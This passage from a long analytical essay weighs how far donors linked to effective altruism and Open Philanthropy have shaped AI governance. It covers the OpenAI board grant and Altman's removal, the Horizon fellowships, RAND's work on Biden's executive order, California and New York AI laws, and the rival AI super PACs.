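Other readers thought the definition covered too much. If Alice goes to a networking event hoping to get a job in housing policy, she increases her influence, but hardly anyone would accuse her of seeking power. Ngo replied that one event is harmless, but that a person who takes every chance to pitch herself to the most powerful people available is doing something different, just as enough grains of sand make a heap. His reply leaves the boundary between the two vague. Another reader pointed out that the Gates Foundation influences governments and technology on a large scale, so people evidently tolerate some ways of gaining power.

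Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, denied that there was a single community. Open Philanthropy could not fund Lightcone because Good Ventures had excluded groups that build up the rationalist community. Habryka also said he had taken steps aimed at getting the effective altruist community to shut down. Ngo compared this to an Episcopalian who admits to an atheist that Episcopalians and Baptists share friends, motives and many policies, but denies that they share a base of power in any meaningful sense. He thought such differences look much larger to insiders than to outsiders. Both men have a point, but the funding ban supports the structural charge in one respect, because a single donor couple could cut an organization off from the field's largest source of money if they did not believe in its work.

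One reader replied to Ngo, accepting his description but rejecting his advice. This person doubted that competent officials or a more legitimate movement would be enough, and expected to need "something much closer to 'our' people in power". Ngo answered that pessimists about AI were biased toward overrating such strategies. The reader agreed that seeking power without limits was "suspicious and icky" and wanted any gain in power to come with constraints on its use. The reader still reasoned from the size of the danger to the need for the right people in charge, much as critics say believers in existential risk do. But this is one forum commenter, who is not known to control any grants.

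### The grant that bought a board seat

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI is a clear case of a funder openly paying for influence. The foundation announced that it would give $30 million over three years as part of a partnership in which Holden Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work. It wrote that it expected the main benefits to come from the partnership, not the money. Moskovitz later defended the grant by saying it might have given the foundation more "say", which is a milder claim than the foundation made at the time.

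This was structural power-seeking by Ngo's definition. The $30 million was also a significant sum for OpenAI. Its founders had announced $1 billion in pledges, but OpenAI later reported receiving only about $130 million in donations, so this gift was nearly a quarter of the total. A donor that large can reasonably expect people to listen. OpenAI might still have found the money elsewhere, as Moskovitz believes, but it would have had to replace one of its largest gifts.

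The grant is weaker evidence that belief in existential risk leads people to seek control. Fear of advanced AI explains why the foundation wanted a board seat, but OpenAI agreed to the arrangement, and one director could not overrule the others. An environmental foundation might buy a stake in an oil company out of similar concern about the company's work.

It is also hard to say what Karnofsky achieved as a director, because nobody has shown which decisions he changed. During his time on the board, OpenAI created a profit-making arm, took a large investment from Microsoft, and built the language models that other companies then hurried to match. Without him it might have moved faster or given safety less weight. He left the board in 2021, the same year that Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined it. The foundation had no right to her seat, but its network had still supplied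 one of the directors who could remove OpenAI's chief executive two years later.

### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. As the board of a nonprofit, it had a duty to make sure that OpenAI's technology benefited humanity, rather than to earn money for investors. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned, and Altman returned within five days.

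Semafor counted three of the six directors as having deep ties to effective altruism. Tasha McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, one of the movement's main organizations, and Toner worked at a think tank that Open Philanthropy funded. The third, Adam D'Angelo, had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of Moskovitz's company, Asana. D'Angelo had voiced similar concerns about AI, but his ties were mainly to Moskovitz, the funder, rather than to the movement, so others count only two directors.

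Two months before the crisis, OpenAI told a journalist that "none of our board members are effective altruists". Nobody was yet blaming the movement for a failed dismissal, so OpenAI was not making excuses. It may have been counting only people who call themselves effective altruists.

However many directors are counted as having ties to effective altruism, they could not have removed Altman by themselves. Removing him took four of the board's six votes, and Altman and his ally Greg Brockman held two of the seats, so all four other directors had to agree. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder. Semafor described his views on AI as broadly sympathetic to effective altruism, but he had also worked directly with Altman for years.

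The directors said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Toner later said that he had withheld information and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. According to OpenAI's summary, a law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board found that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not a dispute about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI commissioned the review after Altman had won, so its findings call for some caution. But Toner had no wish to protect Altman, and she also described a chief executive whom the board could not trust, which might lead the directors of any company to dismiss him.

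Other reports better support the charge that the directors acted on doctrine. The *New York Times* reported that when executives warned that OpenAI might collapse, Toner answered that this could be consistent with the board's mission. Directors also reportedly asked Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and he declined. To a critic, the directors look like believers who would rather destroy a company, or give it to an ally, than lose control of it. However, OpenAI had put its mission above its investors in its charter, and had promised there to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to building human-level AI. The directors could have reached the same view from the charter without believing in longtermism, so their conduct is not enough to tell whether they acted on that belief or on their duty as directors.

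Habryka later argued that the effective altruists on the board had never had much influence over OpenAI. Ngo was less sure, because people who worried about safety had done some of the company's best work, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. He thought OpenAI and the safety community had been building a shared base of power but could not maintain it. The crisis partly supports both views. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, but they had not won over the staff, Microsoft or the investors, and could not make the dismissal last. Louise Matsakis, who wrote the Semafor article, blamed the movement's isolation from people with practical experience. An early report said that the directors had consulted neither lawyers nor communications specialists.

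Jaan Tallinn told Semafor that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and concluded that "the world should not rely on such governance working as intended". This fits poorly with the idea that he belongs to a self-appointed vanguard. But a donor who has given up on controlling AI through company boards may put more money into government policy, where a success would affect every company.

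## What have funded advisers done in government?

A donor who wants to influence AI policy can pay the salary of someone who works in government. Open Philanthropy began doing this in 2022 through a fellowship that became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains specialists in AI and biotechnology and helps them find posts in Washington. The foundation has also paid for research at think tanks whose staff advise officials and sometimes become officials.

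Reports about these advisers often treat access as influence. Suppose a funded adviser works for a senator and recommends a bill that would make AI companies report their safety tests. The adviser has had access and given advice, and if the senator introduces the bill, she has adopted that advice. But if she had already promised a colleague to introduce it, the adviser had no counterfactual influence, however closely the bill matches the recommendation. Journalists can usually document the access and sometimes the advice, but they can rarely find out what an official would otherwise have done.

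### Who chooses, pays and supervises a fellow

Horizon chooses the fellows. According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), which reproduces the call for the 2027 group, applicants answer written questions, do interviews, provide references, and complete a short paid work test. Successful applicants then train part-time for about ten weeks. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot said that fellows learn who the main players in policy are and how to write for them, and hear from guest speakers with government experience.

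Horizon fellows and their host offices choose each other. Fellows decide which offices to approach, while Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Most fellows receive several offers. So neither Horizon nor its donors can assign someone to a particular senator, but Horizon does decide which fellows are available to hire.

Horizon pays its fellows' salaries. For the 2027 group, these start at $78,000 for junior fellows, who may work only at think tanks, $130,000 for ordinary fellows, and $190,000 for senior fellows, a new category. The host directs all the daily work. An office therefore gets a specialist without spending its own budget, which is a good reason to take one even if nobody there cares about AI catastrophe.

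The ethics rules depend on where the fellow works. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which reporters usually cite as the legal basis for these placements, deals mainly with executive agencies. Anyone assigned to an agency under the Act must obey federal conflict-of-interest law, which generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances or their employer's. Congress has its own rules. Under House ethics guidance, an office should not give an outside-funded fellow duties that benefit the sponsor, directly or indirectly, other than through what the fellow learns.

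These rules do not fit Horizon well. Horizon employs the fellows and owns no AI company, but its main early donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, held a stake in Anthropic, and a rule about sponsors may not cover a sponsor's donors.

### What Politico found in 2023

Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in Politico in October 2023, made Horizon well known. He reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State and for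 two congressional committees that handle AI.

Bordelon also reported that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the people who became Horizon's first fellows. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, also sat on Anthropic's board, according to Bordelon, though the foundation said he had no financial interest in the company.

Much of this came from the organizations' own websites, and several of the offices confirmed that they had fellows, so it is good evidence of access. Bordelon went further, writing that the fellows "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills". He cited photographs of two fellows at a closed Senate meeting on AI and an Open Philanthropy web page that listed drafting legislation among a fellow's likely tasks. Neither source can show whether a fellow wrote any part of a bill, or which part.

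He relied on critics for the claim that the network might benefit OpenAI and Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written a White House blueprint on AI and civil rights, argued that licensing would entrench the leading companies. Both also wanted Congress to focus on the harm AI was already doing. Neither described anything a particular fellow had done.

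Two ethics specialists had different objections. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests. Applied strictly, this rule would prevent a foundation concerned with medicine from paying a doctor to work on health policy. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked only for full disclosure of where the fellows come from. He thought routing the money through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide its origin.

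The claims grew stronger as others repeated them. Lazzaro's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Fortune, 2023) said that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence" and that the fellows were "directly influencing AI policy". But Bordelon had found many of the fellows' names on Horizon's public website and had qualified his claim about their influence with "appear".

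### The replies

Zwetsloot told Politico that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said the foundation had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, even while the program was part of the foundation.

Bordelon found an August 2022 document that complicates these statements. In it, Open Philanthropy wrote that it would consider applicants who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks" and in what technology might do over the long term. It added that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. The mention of catastrophic risks, which Horizon later dropped, suggests that the foundation originally wanted people who cared about the same problems. Even without screening, a fellowship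 in AI and biotechnology will attract many people who worry about them.

The congressional offices stressed that they were in charge. Heinrich's spokesperson said his fellow always worked under senior staff. Young's spokesperson said his biosecurity fellow had little to do with AI policy, and an aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on a law about computer chips and science funding. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with his plan to license AI companies. These answers deserve some caution too, because offices have an interest in saying that nobody else writes their policy.

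In May 2024 Senators Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published a roadmap for AI policy. They called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defense, left most regulation to the committees and did not propose licensing. If fellows were placed with three of the four senators to obtain a licensing law, the plan failed. Only drafts or the recollections of staff could show whether the fellows added or improved passages on testing or biosecurity.

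Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley did propose licensing. But Sam Altman had recommended a licensing agency to Blumenthal's subcommittee in May 2023, so the idea didn't have to come from a fellow.

Some of the fellows' best-documented work had nothing to do with AI catastrophe. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy about one fellow who helped run the federal program that gave out free COVID tests and masks, and others who worked on checking AI tools for unfairness and on Russian biotechnology. He chose these examples himself, however, and was unlikely to volunteer one that confirmed Bordelon's suspicions.

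### Export controls and the Republican offices

Two years later the Washington Examiner, a conservative newspaper, took up the subject in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Its complaint concerned export controls, the rules that stop American companies from selling advanced chips to China. One fellow had supported such controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that enforces them. Both received offers to stay in government.

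The paper's best example was Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. While he had a Horizon fellow, his office and Senator Elizabeth Warren's jointly wrote letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before foreign ones. The Senate added it to the annual defense bill, but Congress left it out of the final version. Banks's office did not answer the paper's question about whether the fellow had helped.

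Here a fellow was working in Banks's office when the senator took a position that many effective altruists support. Bordelon found nothing this specific about a bill. But a Republican who wants to restrain China has ample reason to restrict chip sales, and the Washington Examiner notes that national security hawks also favor the controls. The fellow may have supplied technical knowledge for something Banks already wanted to do. Someone close to Horizon also told the paper that fellows disagree about export controls and that some have published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI.

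By the paper's count, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had also hosted fellows. A funder would find it hard to impose a single policy through hosts who disagree this much, but one who mainly wanted to keep AI risk on the agenda after a change of government might want fellows in both parties' offices.

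### How large the program is now

The Horizon Institute for Public Service has grown quickly. By January 2026 it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and expected to add 35 that year, its largest group so far, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). By July it was telling applicants that they would join more than 100 fellows and alumni. According to Opportunity Desk, Horizon has also started a second program, which sends experienced specialists to executive branch offices as quickly as possible to work on AI security.

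In a notice posted by Rutgers University, Horizon lists the Department of War and the White House among its past hosts. The Department of War, which posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September 2026, had therefore accepted at least one adviser from a program that Open Philanthropy started. Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, lists Michael Kratsios as a Horizon board member. Trump later made him the White House's science adviser.

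An ordinary fellow costs about $150,000 a year at the pay offered to the 2027 group, including a benefits payment and money for training. Thirty-five would cost about $5.3 million. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, by Lazzaro's figures. The comparison somewhat understates fellows' access, since lobbyists have to ask for meetings and fellows work in the office every day. But fellows also take instructions from the politician they work for.

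Skaggs's request for disclosure is harder to meet for Horizon's funding than for its placements, which Horizon publishes. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million in 2023, about 39% of that sum. Roughly $17.4 million came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, the National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable. These organizations manage donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends grants, and their public filings do not name the donor behind each grant. Horizon says it accepts no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs, and Zwetsloot has said that it refuses donors who want particular policy outcomes. Outsiders still cannot tell whether the $17.4 million, more than half of the total, came from a broad range of people or from a few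 who know one another.

Horizon has probably affected careers more than bills. It says over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy and government work. The charity evaluator Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows for its report *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, and all of them said the program had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. Their answers are evidence that Horizon changed their career choices, but the fellows benefited from the program, and the answers don't show what they did in their jobs. Founders Pledge, which recommends Horizon to donors, admits that it is too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

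### Older fellowships

Congress has relied on borrowed experts for decades. The American Political Science Association runs one of the oldest programs, and its *Fellowship FAQs* refers applicants to partner organizations that sponsor their own fellows. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, pays medical professionals to spend a year on Capitol Hill. Travis Moore, a former House staffer, copied that model when he founded TechCongress, which had placed 140 technology specialists in congressional offices by early 2026, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026).

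TechCongress fellows have contributed to important documents. Victoria Houed, placed with the Speaker of the House, helped write an antitrust report on digital markets and later worked on AI policy at the Commerce Department. Lars Erik Schonander helped a Senate committee prepare proposals to renew a multibillion-dollar research program for small businesses. It would be odd if Horizon's fellows never did similar work. The two programs also have similar placement procedures. TechCongress' *How to host a fellow* encourages fellows to look for offices that match their priorities and politics, and leaves hiring to the office.

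Industry pays for some advisers more directly. In December 2023 Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were supporting AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed in Senate offices. A company that sells AI has a clearer financial interest in AI policy than a foundation whose donors own some Anthropic shares, so objections to Horizon based on its donors' investments apply more strongly to this arrangement.

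Horizon and Open Philanthropy both answered Bordelon by citing TechCongress and the science association as precedents. These programs are older than Horizon and have other supporters, so they are still valid precedents. But Horizon's filings for 2023 list grants of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the association, so the programs are no longer fully separate from the network that critics want to compare with them.

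Horizon differs most clearly from the health foundation's program in how concentrated its early money was. Many hospitals, insurers, unions and charities try to influence health policy, but in 2023 very few organizations paid for independent AI expertise in Washington. Venkatasubramanian compared Open Philanthropy's network to the one built by former Google head Eric Schmidt, calling both "the same playbook". Both supporters and critics told Bordelon that the network had grown because Congress lacked technical staff. Zwetsloot said he hoped that fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary, which would require Congress to pay for the experts itself.

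### RAND and Biden's AI order

The best-documented case in which advice made it into a government decision involves RAND, a think tank that has advised the American military since the 1940s. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants at his discretion. He had overseen policy on technology and national security in the Biden White House and has long had ties to effective altruism.

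That April, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked in the White House alongside Matheny, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties and asked the recipients to keep it "off the public internet". RAND confirmed the email to Politico and said that Alstott had wanted the plan kept private because it wasn't final. Alstott had stressed that it was "not a RAND report". People in Washington often circulate unfinished proposals, but keeping them private prevents the public from debating them.

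Matheny publicly recommended licensing, to a House committee and in the *Washington Post*. Alstott testified in the Senate about the danger that AI could help create biological weapons, and Senator Mitt Romney said that this and other testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". RAND's experts had access and evidently impressed at least one senator, but Congress did not pass a licensing law during that term.

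The White House was more receptive. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, which Trump revoked in January 2025. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny told RAND's staff at an internal meeting shortly before the signing that its analyses had "informed new export controls" and "a key executive action" that he expected the White House to take the following week. In December, Bordelon reported that RAND had helped to draft the order and had advanced its reporting requirements, citing a recording of a RAND meeting and a researcher who knew about the drafting. Matheny may have overstated RAND's influence to encourage his staff, but his remark is still strong evidence that RAND advised the government on the order, and good evidence that officials used some of the advice.

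Several provisions cover subjects that people at RAND had worked on. One concerns model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. VentureBeat reported in January 2024 that RAND researchers had been studying how to protect weights from theft.

| What the order required | RAND's related work | How closely they match |
|---|---|---|
| Developers had to tell the government when they trained models above 10^26 calculations, and share safety test results | Alstott and Matheny recommended licensing | Partly: developers had to report but did not need permission |
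| The same developers had to report how they protected model weights | Research on securing weights | Closely |
| A much lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Biosecurity research and Alstott's testimony | Same concern, but other biosecurity groups shared it |

The order also dealt with civil rights, privacy, jobs and immigration, so RAND's subjects were only part of it. The overlap does not establish where the ideas came from. In July 2023 seven leading AI companies had already promised the White House to test their models before release and protect the model weights. The order turned parts of those promises into reporting requirements. RAND may have influenced the promises too, but so may the companies, other think tanks and the government's own specialists.

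Mark Beall, who used to run AI policy at the Pentagon, told VentureBeat that many American officials had worked on AI "long before self-promoted 'effective altruists' stumbled into Washington policymaking circles". He said it was wrong to think that officials were being duped. Beall helped set up the Pentagon's AI center and may be protective of its record, but his company takes no philanthropic money, and he has no apparent reason to defend Open Philanthropy.

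Matheny and Alstott also had access before the 2023 grants, because both had recently worked in the White House. Open Philanthropy added money for more research and staff time. That may have made RAND's advice more detailed or ready sooner, which can matter a great deal when officials are drafting in a hurry. RAND would probably have given some advice on the order without the grants.

RAND told Politico that strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis, and that the $15.5 million had no bearing on its recommendations. The sum was a small part of RAND's annual income of hundreds of millions of dollars. Marek Posard, a RAND sociologist who considers effective altruist beliefs unhelpful in AI policy, told VentureBeat that the organization is "not set up" for anyone to push an ideological agenda. These replies would answer an accusation that Open Philanthropy dictated conclusions,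 but a funder who already agrees with a chief executive can have much the same effect by giving him more money to spend.

Matheny also joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, in September 2023 and stayed until the end of the year. He was therefore a trustee of an AI company while RAND, which he ran, was advising on an order that would regulate the company. RAND said it had reviewed the position for conflicts and called him "financially disinterested". He had no shares to profit from, but he had a duty to Anthropic's mission, and officials reading RAND's advice were entitled to know that.

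RAND's influence had limits. Around the end of 2023, members of Congress, including leaders of the House Science Committee, objected to a possible AI research partnership between RAND and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that writes technical standards. The committee had a Horizon fellow at the time, but this evidently did not stop it from questioning RAND, which had the same funder as Horizon.

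### CSET and the control of chips

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University depended on Open Philanthropy far more than RAND did. The foundation gave CSET $55 million before it opened in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. Politico wrote that Open Philanthropy funded CSET almost entirely. CSET called the foundation its largest donor and said that the center had complete discretion over its own research and recommendations. Matheny was CSET's first director, and Zwetsloot worked there before he started Horizon.

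CSET would hardly exist in its present form without that $97 million, so the money clearly and greatly increased the supply of research. Its effect on policy is less certain. CSET researchers recommended export controls on the equipment used to make advanced chips, and some of its staff, including Matheny, joined the Biden administration in 2021. In October 2022 the administration restricted sales of both that equipment and advanced AI chips to China. It looks as if the funding helped bring about the policy.

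But the first Trump administration had already pressed the Netherlands to stop the most advanced chipmaking machines from reaching China when CSET was barely a year old. American officials were moving toward such restrictions for military reasons. CSET's contribution was most likely technical, since a government that wants to restrict chips has to know which machines China cannot make for itself. That help may have made the controls more effective, or brought them forward, without causing the decision to impose them.

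### Britain in 2023

Bordelon wrote in Politico that researchers affiliated with effective altruism and focused on long-term risks "now largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. The claim was a single sentence without names or evidence, but the British government had brought in people with such concerns. In June 2023 it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had put money into Anthropic and had warned publicly about "God-like AI", to lead a £100 million taskforce on advanced systems. Matt Clifford, another investor, helped to organize the international summit on AI safety that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted at Bletchley Park that November.

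Paul Christiano was one of the taskforce's advisers, and his Alignment Research Center, which had received money from Open Philanthropy, was an early partner. So was the Center for AI Safety, to which the foundation had given $5.2 million. Unlike Horizon's fellows, the taskforce was publicly funded, and ministers had chosen its head. Open Philanthropy had helped fund organizations that the British government consulted, which is a less direct form of access than paying the salary of someone in a minister's office.

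Much of the advice that people in this field were giving appears in the results. The summit focused on the most advanced models, and 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tested models with the companies' cooperation but had no power to block them. Sunak said in the same period that Britain would not rush to regulate, so it is misleading to say that anyone dominated its regulation of AI. People in this field had more influence over what the government studied than over what companies had to do.

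AI companies also had their own access to government. In May 2023 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement afterward mentioned existential threats. He would have heard that warning from the companies even if no foundation had paid for any of the research.

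## Has the money changed laws or elections?

Influence on laws and elections is easier to trace than the advice funded advisers give officials, which usually stays private. A bill goes through public drafts, so anyone can compare what its supporters first asked for with what a governor signed. In elections for Congress, outside groups must tell the Federal Election Commission (FEC) what they spend for and against each candidate.

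### California's first attempt

Donor-funded groups helped create SB 1047, the 2024 California bill on the most expensive AI models. In California, an outside organization can sponsor a bill that a legislator introduces, which means it helps write the text and campaigns for it. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, and one sponsor was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee. Others were the youth group Encode Justice and the lobbying arm of the Economic Security Project, which had little to do with effective altruism. Chris Hughes, who co-founded Facebook with Moskovitz and others, had helped start the project to campaign for a guaranteed income. The project was mainly interested in the bill's public computing center for researchers.

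The sponsors wanted developers to test their largest models for catastrophic abilities, be able to shut them down, and certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. A new state agency would have supervised this. In August 2024 legislators dropped the agency and the perjury penalty. They also narrowed the attorney general's power to act before a model had done harm, which Anthropic had asked them to remove.

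The bill then passed both houses easily. Its supporters included Elon Musk, the actors' union, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The large AI companies opposed it, as did Andreessen's firm and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous.

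The sponsors probably made the bill much more likely to be written. Few other organizations in 2024 had both the expertise to draft a state law on AI catastrophe and a reason to ask for one. They had much less influence on the governor, who signed more than a dozen AI bills on other subjects, such as faked videos, around the same time. Nobody outside his office knows whether the companies' opposition or his stated objection mattered more to him.

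### What survived in the next two laws

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to recommend a policy. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 the group recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect reports of incidents, and that the law protect employees who speak out. Wiener built much of his next bill, SB 53, on these recommendations.

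The donors' network was at least as close to SB 53 as it had been to SB 1047. Encode and the Economic Security Project's California group sponsored SB 53, together with the Secure AI Project, whose co-founder Nick Beckstead had run the FTX Future Fund. But the sponsors asked for less than they had in SB 1047. The law that Newsom signed in September 2025 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not require developers to be able to shut a model down, and legislators removed a requirement for yearly outside audits that would have started in 2030.

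As part of its lawsuit against Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode while the group was campaigning for SB 53, and asked for its communications about the bill. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk, a rival, was behind its critics. Nathan Calvin of Encode denied that Musk funded the group and accused OpenAI of intimidation.

New York's RAISE Act was weakened more before it became law. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* describes the version that the legislature passed in 2025, which would have required large developers to publish safety protocols, report serious incidents to the state attorney general, and ensure that their models created no unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of losses above $1 billion. Before signing the bill that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the clause on unreasonable risk, cut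 the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million, and brought the wording much closer to California's. New York's law still requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

Both states kept the duty to disclose but dropped the provisions that might have stopped a company from releasing a model. Encode and its allies can fairly claim to have kept the subject in front of legislators for two years. The governors decided how far the laws would go, and both chose terms that the leading companies could accept.

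### Biden's order and the fight over state laws

The funders' best-documented federal success, the reporting rules that RAND had helped with in Biden's executive order on AI, lasted less than 15 months. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. AI companies and executives gave generously to his inauguration, but those gifts cannot have bought the decision, because the Republican platform had already promised in July 2024 to repeal the order. Andreessen's support for Trump that summer might have encouraged the repeal, although Republicans had other reasons to undo what Biden had done.

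The next fight was over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Groups concerned with AI catastrophe had campaigned against it, but so had child-safety organizations, Republican governors and most state attorneys general. With opposition that broad, the Senate would very probably have removed the ban even if the AI-catastrophe groups had not campaigned.

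Congressional leaders failed again when they tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, quotes Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies, who blamed preemption's unpopularity on Trump's reliance on an adviser from the technology industry. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. Pigman (2026), in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*, described the administration's attempts in February as "repeated - and so far unsuccessful".

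The White House published a framework for preemption in March 2026. Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with the industry's largest election group, urged Congress to adopt it, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s*. Public First Action, which received $40 million from Anthropic, opposed preemption. Amodei called it "too blunt", although Anthropic's leaked draft would have overridden much state law. The two sides were still arguing about preemption after the November elections.

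Lobbying spending is a poor guide to who won these fights. According to federal disclosures, Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000, and no AI-safety group came near Meta's total. But Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI, and the disclosures don't break down its spending by subject. Heavy spending also doesn't guarantee success. Truthout's *The Tech Oligarchs Have Captured Washington* reports that the cryptocurrency companies Coinbase and Ripple spent $18 million on lobbying between 2025 and August 2026, and that crypto donors gave more than $88 million to Trump's main political committee. In September 2026, the bill they wanted failed to advance in the Senate by 49 votes to 50.

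Later that month, two weeks after calling AI risk a hoax, Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with six technology executives. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to make sure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Truthout points out that it did not explicitly include liability or enforcement. Advocates of regulation had asked for outside checks with legal force, but the companies only promised to accept checks. Trump dealt directly with the companies, while his allies were attacking the advocates.

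### The election groups

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. It must disclose its donors. A 501(c)(4) group is a nonprofit that may lobby and do some election work, usually without naming its donors. If such a group gives money to a super PAC, voters can see the group's name but usually not who funded the group.

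Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, is the AI industry's largest super PAC. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm gave it at least $50 million, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna together gave $25 million. It wants one national set of rules, without restrictions that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". It spends through Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

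Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, created Public First to oppose it. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, is tied to a Democratic super PAC called Jobs and Democracy, a Republican one called Defending Our Values, and a bipartisan one (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Amodei gave $1 million (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026).

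Some of the other donors are part of the effective altruism community. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* names Jan Leike and Peter Lofgren, who both work at Anthropic, and the Berkeley researcher Michael Cohen, who gave $500,000. The nonprofit Public First Action gave its super PACs at least $5.5 million more, from unknown donors. This is awkward for a group that lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. Leading the Future's largest donors, by contrast, are publicly known. US tax law bars charitable foundations such as Good Ventures from supporting candidates, but the people who endow them may spend their own money, and Public First Action would not have to disclose their gifts publicly.

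Curi (2026) interviewed Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's effective altruism community, for *AI safety money floods into political races*. Eliosoff said he started giving after he saw Leading the Future raise money, because he feared that AI companies would frighten candidates into silence, as he thought the crypto industry had done in 2024. The dates fit his account, since Public First also started after Leading the Future.

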